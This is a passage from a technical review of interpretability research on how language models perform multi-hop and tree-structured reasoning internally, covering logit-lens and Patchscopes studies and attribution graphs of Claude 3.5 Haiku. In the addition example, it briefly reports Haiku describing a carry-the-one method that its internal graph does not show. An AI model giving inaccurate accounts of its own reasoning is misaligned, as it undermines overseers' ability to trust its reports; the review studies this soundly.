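The model in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works forwards. The prompt contains five chains of the form A → B, B → C, and the model has to get from a given A to its C. Layer 1 copies each parent to its child, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Layer 2 finds B, and layer 3 finds C. Every A leads to only one C, so the model never has to choose between branches as it moves forwards.

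The direction can also depend on how a model is allowed to compute. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of one four-layer model on puzzles like those in ProsQA, each with two candidate answers. All five did well on chains of three to six steps, though the version that answers immediately was less reliable. That version and one with extra blank tokens to compute on both relied heavily on a shortcut, the number of edges pointing at each candidate. A third version, which writes out a proof, used a similar shortcut to choose its first step.

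The two remaining versions feed their final vector back in as the next input, so they can take several steps without writing anything. They did best on chains of up to 12 steps, and the team found signs of a forward search in them. In the version with the clearest signs, the team rewired the graph at a chosen depth so that the other candidate became correct, then transplanted the internal vector from the rewired run. When the change was near the start of the chain, the transplant could redirect the answer from early steps, but when the change was deeper, it could do so only at later steps. The test has a specific predicted answer, and its results are evidence for the order of the search as well as its content. None of the five versions showed a clear backward search.

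A model may find paths without searching step by step. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to find shortest paths in networks of up to 10 nodes, with 99.42 per cent accuracy. They found no evidence of the usual algorithms, which build up a path from shorter ones. The model seems to give each edge a set of coordinates, with similar coordinates for edges close together in the network, and then to pick the next edge by its distance from the target. A program they wrote using this method scored 99.32 per cent. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses this method, and the evidence for the coordinates is correlational. But if the model does use it, a tree of intermediate nodes would describe a computation the model doesn't perform.

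In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer learns an exact algorithm when trained on problems within its depth limit, while training on larger problems pushes it towards a heuristic based on counting each node's edges. Brinkmann and colleagues' model seems to have learned both an exact algorithm and a heuristic, with the heuristic used for cases too deep for climbing alone.

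### Do pretrained models climb trees?

Brinkmann and colleagues leave this open. Their format makes the task unusually clean because it uses one token for a node as a parent and a different token for the same node as a child, a distinction ordinary language does not provide. Trees are also a special case. As *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out, a tree has at most one path between two nodes, so the model hardly needs to search by trying routes and backing out of them.

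*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its task was to name the first node on the way to a target in a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches. With four or five branches, attention in a small transformer trained from scratch moved from the target back towards the centre over successive layers. With two branches, the model solved the task without showing this pattern. The model never learned to look four steps ahead, even with 32 layers. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single depth, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' training trees mixed short and long paths, which probably made the longer paths easier to learn.

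Xu and colleagues also tested large pretrained models without letting them write out their reasoning. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned to look five steps ahead, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with three solved examples in the prompt. When a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B failed on deeper graphs, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the centre. A model that climbs from the target and runs out of layers would make this mistake, while one that searches outwards from the centre would be less likely to. This evidence is only behavioural, so it doesn't show which layer finds which node.

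Guo and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters guess among the possible endpoints when a prompt contains more than one chain, much as their small model did early in training. A few steps of fine-tuning fixed this. The similarity suggests that the large and small models share a mechanism, but different mechanisms could produce similar changes in accuracy. A direct test would be to swap the middle item of a chain inside the large models and check whether the answer changes to the matching endpoint.

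## Questions that need several facts: does each layer resolve the next step?

Brinkmann and colleagues' model reads its edges from the prompt, but a language model completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has to supply two facts itself: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Each fact is one hop, so this is a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the hops. One hypothesis is that early layers find Lennon and later layers use that result to find Ono. If so, a list of what the model represents at each layer would give its reasoning tree, from the leaves to the root.

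### Looking for the bridge entity

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts. For the first hop, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. They took a layer's vector at the end of a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as though that layer were the last. This gave a score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity. The score was higher for this description than for an altered one, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'", in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

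The test for the second hop was whether changing the model's internal state to raise the score for "Stevie Wonder" made its answer more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did 60 per cent of the time. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent by chance. For some types of question, the figure was above 80 per cent. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. So Llama 2 often had the bridge entity available, but there was only moderate evidence that it used the entity.

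Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked at which layer each entity appears. They used Patchscopes, a decoding method in which the model itself describes one of its vectors:

1. Run the question and copy the vector at one token position and layer.
2. Start a second prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Replace the vector at "x" with the copied one and let the model continue writing.

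If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the copied vector counts as containing Lennon. The team inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted the entity as present if any continuation mentioned it. Patchscopes can find entities in early layers where the logit lens misses them.

The method is less precise about timing. The inserted vector still passes through the remaining layers of the second run, and those layers might finish turning "performer of Imagine" into "John Lennon". A success at layer 5 therefore shows that the vector contains enough information for the model to name Lennon, but not that the model had already identified him by that layer in the original run.

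Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models. The table gives the average layer at which each entity could first be decoded in questions the model answered correctly, and the share of questions where decoding worked at all.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at end of first hop ("Imagine") | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
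| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at the last token, as the hypothesis predicts. But at the last token, the answer appears before the bridge entity in three of the models, including Llama 3 8B. These models may pass the bridge entity along in a form that Patchscopes cannot read, or they may reach the answer another way.

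The team also blocked attention from the last token to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. In 78 to 97 per cent of correct cases, either this changed the answer or decoding found the bridge entity at the last token. A changed answer shows that the answer depends on information from the blocked position, but that position also holds the word "Imagine", so the needed information could be something other than Lennon.

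### Feeding later states back into earlier layers

Models often fail a two-hop question even though they store both facts. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop. To test this, they ran a question, copied a vector from a later layer, and inserted it at the same token position in an earlier layer of a second run. This "back-patching" lets the model use its early layers again.

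Back-patching produced the correct answer to 32 to 66 per cent of previously failed questions, depending on the model and token position. However, the team counted a question as solved if any pair of source and target layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs at each position, and some might produce the right answer by chance. Inserting vectors from unrelated questions at the same pairs of layers would show how often this happens. The team says back-patching is not yet a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

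*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives another explanation for the failures. It tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about family relations, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Of the three names compared for each question, the correct answer (here Leopold) scored highest in 52.3 per cent of the questions, and the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) scored highest in 42.4 per cent. In the wrong cases, late layers copied information about the bridge entity to the end of the prompt. This activated some knowledge of the second fact, but it raised the bridge entity's own score even more. So the model can find the bridge entity, start to use it, and still give the wrong answer.

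### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Both 2024 studies used two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains from MQuAKE, a dataset with up to four hops and labelled intermediate facts. A four-hop question would be "On which continent is the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born?" The chain runs from "Imagine" to Lennon, Ono, Japan and Asia.

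The study tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. Its main analysis used only questions where the model answered the full question and each separate hop correctly. That left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama 3, and 233, 133 and 42 for GPT-J. The study applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject ("Imagine" in the example) and at the last token of the question. The table shows the unfiltered results for Llama 3. The last column covers only questions in which both entities were decodable.

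| Hops | First bridge entity at subject: average first layer | Final answer at last token: average first layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% of 116 |

On four-hop questions, the final answer becomes decodable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On two-hop questions, the average order is not inverted, although the answer comes first in more than a third of individual cases. In GPT-J, the average order is not inverted on four-hop questions either. The first bridge entity becomes decodable at layer 5.37 and the answer at 9.47.

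#### Is the early answer real?

Text that Patchscopes produces from early layers can be close to random, and random text often mentions well-known countries and cities. With 32 target layers and three continuations for each, every vector gives the model 96 chances to name the answer. The earliest success can therefore be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues tried two filters based on how similar each continuation was to the question. One kept the most similar 10 per cent across the whole dataset, and the other kept the most similar 10 per cent for each question. The answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity with both filters, but the first reduced the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.17, with the answer at 5.76 and the bridge entity at 5.93. The second left a gap of 0.78, with the answer at 5.10 and the bridge entity at 5.88. Counting how often Patchscopes names a wrong answer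 of the same type, such as another continent, would give a better estimate of the noise.

The two entities are also at different positions, and the model might find the first bridge entity at a position that the team did not examine. Comparing entities only at the last token avoids this mismatch. The four-hop averages there are in reverse order for Llama 3: 19.43 for the first bridge entity, 13.18 and 6.08 for the next two, and 4.24 for the answer. But a model that resolves the hops in order does not need to copy every bridge entity to the last token. Decoding can also miss an entity that is present, so an entity may be there before the layer where it is first decoded.

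Guessing could explain some early answers. The word "continent" leaves only a few possibilities, so an early layer might favour "Asia" before the model has identified the song's performer. Because the main analysis covers only correct answers, these early guesses would tend to match the final answer. The inversion is still evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which nothing about the answer appears until the model has found every bridge entity. But it is compatible with a model that guesses early and also resolves the hops in order.

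#### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues propose a "recall-and-extract" account. Early MLPs recall many facts related to the words so far, including facts from later hops, and attention in deeper layers selects the answer. The model may use several routes at once:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

A model can answer a question that needs several facts by working through the steps in order or by recalling the answer directly. Suppose the first route has a weight of 0.6 and is right with probability 0.9, and the second has a weight of 0.4 and is right with probability 0.5. The overall probability of a right answer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This formula holds for any set of routes, so evidence for this account has to come from showing that a particular route affects the answer, not from a good fit.

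To look for such effects, the team added random noise to the subject's input vector and stored the resulting activations. They then inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early activations had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. Replacing deep attention outputs at the last token had clear effects that also grew with the number of hops, which fits the proposed selection stage.

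The results for the early layers fit the account less well. Llama 3 shows the inversion most clearly but relies much less than GPT-J on the early state at the end of the question, while GPT-J shows no inversion in its four-hop averages. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be mostly a by-product. The noise experiment cannot settle this because it removes everything that the position has received from the subject. A better test would replace only the information about "Asia" with information about "Africa" and check whether the output shifts towards "Africa".

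Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching as strengthening early recall of the answer, rather than giving the model more layers in which to use a bridge entity it resolved late. The existing back-patching results fit both explanations.

### Reaching the answer without the bridge

A model can also answer a multi-hop question through a shortcut, a direct association between the question's words and the answer. For the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could associate Johansson with the United States without having learned her year of birth.

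Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by deleting parts of each question. If a model still said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question. This removes questions that a model can answer by simple association, but not those where it has memorised an answer to the whole phrase. A stricter test uses questions whose subject and answer rarely appear together in training text, or facts that the researchers invented.

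*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) took the second approach. It fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and tested whether the models could combine two facts without writing out any reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. They could not have memorised an answer that depends on an invented fact, so these successes are good evidence that models can combine facts internally.

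Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for the older GPT-4. Users cannot turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

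No model did much better than chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. Yet the much smaller Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 of the 840 four-hop MQuAKE questions that Liu and colleagues sorted. The MQuAKE questions may use better-known facts, but the difference suggests that many of them can be answered by shortcuts. Layer-order inversion is strongest on these questions, so it may partly reflect how easy they are to guess.

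#### Two ways to compute the same composition

Even when a question has no obvious shortcut, a model may bypass the bridge entity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as finding a word's antonym and then translating that antonym into Spanish. When a model could solve each hop, they used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result f(x).

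When Llama 3 3B found a word's antonym and translated it into Spanish, the English antonym was clearly decodable before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never became decodable, even when the answer was correct. Across all examples, 82 per cent showed either a strong signal of the intermediate step or almost none. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of this signal (r² = 0.22), so the model can also answer correctly without a decodable intermediate step. The logit lens can miss such a step, but Patchscopes gave similar results, and an intervention also supported the distinction between the two ways of answering.

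The geometry of the model's vectors partly predicts whether it computes the intermediate result or maps the input directly to the answer. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gives a vector close to the output vector for the answer. The better this works, the weaker the signal for the intermediate result tends to be (r² = 0.65). This is a correlation across tasks, but it suggests that a model may skip the intermediate result when a simple direct mapping is available.

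#### New questions, no second step

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) show that a model can answer unseen two-hop questions without taking two steps. They trained small models on single facts, such as a → b and b → c, but on no two-hop questions, and the models could not combine the facts. When the team added trivial examples that map the bridge entity to itself (b → b), the models began to answer two-hop questions.

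Their simplest model has one layer, so it cannot work through steps in sequence. Each input word gives every possible output a fixed score, and the model adds up each output's scores. The invented numbers below show how this can work.

| Input | Lennon | Ono | Someone else's spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| performer | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| spouse | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Imagine + performer | 5 | −1 | −2 |
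| Imagine + performer + spouse | −1 | 5 | 4 |

"Performer" favours performers, "spouse" favours spouses, and "Imagine" slightly favours Ono over other spouses. Together, these three words give the right answer, although the model never identifies Lennon and then looks up his spouse.

The slight preference for Ono comes from training. The examples "Lennon → Lennon" and "Lennon, spouse → Ono" train the model to associate Lennon's input with both names. The model must also learn to map "Imagine" to Lennon. Lin and colleagues prove that gradient descent favours solutions in which different inputs share patterns, so "Imagine" acquires some of Lennon's association with Ono.

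This shortcut works almost perfectly when each subject has one first-hop relation, but accuracy falls steadily as that number rises to nine. Ordinary GPT-2 models show a similar decline and similar patterns of output scores, so Lin and colleagues infer that these models use the same shortcut. That is plausible, but a deeper model could fail on the same questions for another reason. The one-layer model still shows that success on new combinations is not enough to establish a reasoning step.

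### When the ability appears in training

In several studies, researchers trained models from scratch to find out when models learn to combine facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts split into two groups. They trained it on every fact individually, but used only facts from group A in the two-hop training examples.

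The model first memorised the training examples. After much more training, it learned to answer new two-hop questions whose facts both came from group A. Later, it improved on questions whose first fact came from group B. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact came from group B, although it had learned those facts individually.

To see why, the team examined the layer 5 vector for the bridge entity. They replaced it with a vector for the same entity from a different fact, and changed the second relation so that the answer could not already be present at the later position. The model usually failed this test early in training. It began to pass with group A vectors as it learned new questions from group A, and with group B vectors as it learned new questions whose first fact came from group B. Adding noise to the vector hurt performance, so the model was using it.

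The second hop fails for a different reason. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and have to look up another fact, which they learn to do only for facts that appeared as the second hop in training. A looped model, in which both hops use the facts stored in the same four layers, fixed the problem.

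#### Predicting every word makes it harder

That fix does not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop sentences, then tested them on questions about entities that had never served as a bridge in the two-hop training sentences. Neither a standard eight-layer transformer nor an ordinary looped model ever answered more than 1.2 per cent correctly. They explain that a looped model can succeed with many more two-hop examples per fact than they used.

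They then designed looped models called Baton, which write the bridge entity into a separate slot as a normal word vector before the second pass. When they trained them to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions reached 98 to 100 per cent. When they trained them to predict every word, as language models do, one of those two versions failed completely. The other peaked at 78 per cent on average and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 per cent in different runs.

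The complete failure occurs because the same vector has to hold the bridge entity and predict the next word. After "the mother of a", the model should identify the mother internally, but in a two-hop sentence it also has to predict another relation, such as "birthplace". When the team removed this prediction from training, accuracy peaked at 81 to 98 per cent but later fell.

The decline in the other version is harder to explain. Adjusting the training targets raised its average peak to 93 per cent but did not prevent the decline. The model could still recall both facts but failed at the second hop. A single test at the end of training could therefore miss an ability the model had earlier.

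#### From small models to large ones

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models can combine two facts after ordinary pretraining, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on at least a trillion tokens. The model reads three people's birth years and statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. It then has to complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of". Random guessing scores 33.3 per cent. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50 per cent, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Without the unrelated text, all the models retrieved a directly stated year almost perfectly.

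These results suggest that two-step reasoning without written steps appears late in ordinary training, but they do not show when models learn to combine facts from memory, because the prompt supplies the facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that even large models still fail some compositions when they can solve every hop. The failure rate fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent for the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

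Differences in training data may explain why large models succeed where small ones fail. The small models' training data has no examples that use certain facts as a second hop. Ordinary text has many more such examples, because it often describes famous people and places indirectly and then says something else about them. This would also explain why fine-tuned models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. If so, an invented first fact followed by a real second fact should be easier than the reverse.

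Greenblatt's results give this explanation mixed support. On a selection of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31 to 52 per cent, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. Both models did better when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent. The extra tokens add positions but no layers, so they do not let the model perform more steps in sequence. They may let it try several recalls in parallel, which would make it more likely to find the bridge entity early enough.

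None of these scores shows whether a large model's answer passes through the bridge entity. Researchers have since tested this in other models by replacing "Texas" in the question about Dallas and by intervening through the Jacobian lens.

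## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, uses "Texas" as an intermediate step when it answers a question about Dallas. The evidence came from an attribution graph, which shows the interpretable features active on one prompt and estimates of how they affect one another and the output. Researchers do not have to decide in advance which intermediate results to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Haiku.

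### How to build a graph

Individual neurons make poor nodes for such a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. At layer ℓ, it reads the residual stream x(ℓ) and computes the activations a(ℓ) of that layer's features:

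a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

E(ℓ) is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later layer, so the imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where each D is another learned matrix. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, with a penalty for active features.

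Simply putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model that often goes wrong. In an 18-layer research model, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. Errors also build up from layer to layer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore make two corrections:

1. They measure how far the transcoder misses the real MLP output at each layer and position, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants are the graph's error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.
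2. They freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the rescaling steps at their values from the original run.

In this local replacement model, one feature affects the input of another linearly. The edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear as separate edges. If a "Texas" feature received 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 0.5 from an error node, its total input would be 4.5.

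Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and rescale the weights entering each node to sum to one. If N is the matrix of these rescaled weights, N² gives the influence of one node on another over two-step paths, N³ over three-step paths, and the sum N + N² + N³ + … over paths of any length. They then keep only the most influential nodes, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

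Finally, the researchers label the features by hand, using the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. They merge features with similar roles into groups called supernodes and draw a simplified diagram of the connections between the groups.

### What is exact and what is estimated

On the original prompt, the local replacement model has the same output as Haiku, and the edges into each feature add up exactly to its input. The error nodes guarantee the matching output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose that features account for 8 units of an MLP output of 10, and an error node supplies the other 2. If a change earlier in the network halves those features, the replacement model's output falls to 6. The same change might lower the real MLP's output to 3 or leave it near 10.

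The graph therefore only estimates how the original model would respond to a change. To check these estimates, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results. The results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps are less certain than single connections.

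The number of steps in the graph also depends on the type of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. A feature's layer in the graph therefore doesn't reliably show when the original model completes a step.

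### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features. The graph matches the question's reasoning tree, in which "Texas" is the intermediate step.

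The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass the two-step path. Such a shortcut could make an answer decodable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity, as in the layer-order inversion that Liu and colleagues reported.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

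Some of the agreement between these experiments and the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed values in place up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph's direct connections predict. They therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's answers.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers built a second graph for the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found its "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

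When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the "Texas" features help produce the answer rather than merely accompany it. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain "Sacramento", because the prompt still says "Dallas". General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce the capital of the state that the researchers inserted.

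The swap does not show how much the ordinary answer depends on the two-step path. Pushing "Texas" below zero while adding "California" could overpower a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. A better way to measure each path's share would be to block one at a time and see how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

The swap also does not establish what the "California" features represent. They might represent the state, or they might just promote several words associated with it, including "Sacramento". To test this, researchers could repeat the swap on "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the features represent the state, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

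#### Other states and other questions

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried similar swaps in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They covered every pair of US states and three other kinds of two-hop question. As a control, they swapped random features, with the same number from each layer.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled features (% redirected) | Random features (% redirected) |
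|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

Swapping features chosen for their high influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, redirected the answers to only 4.2 per cent of the capital questions. Birardi and Paulo also let attention respond to the swaps, whereas Anthropic kept it fixed. These are good reasons to think that the labelled features affect the answer and that the Dallas result is not limited to one prompt or model.

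For each pair, the team tried every combination of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and kept the best result. The 72.8 per cent success rate therefore includes more than swaps of the state alone, and activating "Sacramento" features could produce "Sacramento" without any use of "California". The comparison with random features is fair because the team ran the same search for them, but only swaps of the state features alone would test the intermediate step.

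### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got this, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph shows a different method with two paths. One estimates the size of the sum and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other combines the last digits in a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features make 95 the likely output. The same features appeared in the graph for the conversation in which the researchers asked about the method.

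"6 plus 9" works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such features. A feature's input, f, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. A feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

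Interventions support the separation between the paths. Inhibiting the feature for a final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. If the estimate of the sum's size depended on whether to carry a 1, those features should have changed too. Inhibiting the size features on the inputs weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

The exact wrong answers are less informative. Without the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But without the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

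Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the team replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

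The *Polymer* swap does not distinguish parallel paths from carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A better test would replace "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" in the original problem and leave the size path unchanged. If the model carries, it would answer 83, because there would be no 1 to add to the tens. If it uses parallel paths, it should answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

The transcoder may also be partly responsible for the table-like features. A review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, published by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, discusses this problem. Earlier work had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but the graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not the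 geometry of the model's vectors, so they may break up a helix that the model uses. Both descriptions could be accurate at different levels, which is an example of the wider problem that several explanations can fit one network.

The review calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Finding the model's general method for addition requires comparing many prompts.

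### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is reconstruction error, which was 21.7 per cent for Haiku's largest transcoder. On some prompts, this error hides the whole explanation. In one request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what in the request had led Haiku to refuse.

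The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may depend on a feature being off. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are inactive, but the standard graph does not show them.

Researchers also have to decide which features belong together, because a single feature is often narrower than the concept they care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so they would have to assemble a "say during" group from several features. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

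In the Haiku study, the team labeled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not regroup features to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes the effects look stronger than if they had chosen the layer in advance. They also usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects, while the graphs give much more detailed predictions about individual features.

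### Explaining attention

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain why a model attends to particular tokens.

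The score for how well a head's query matches a key is a product of the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and a fixed matrix W. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

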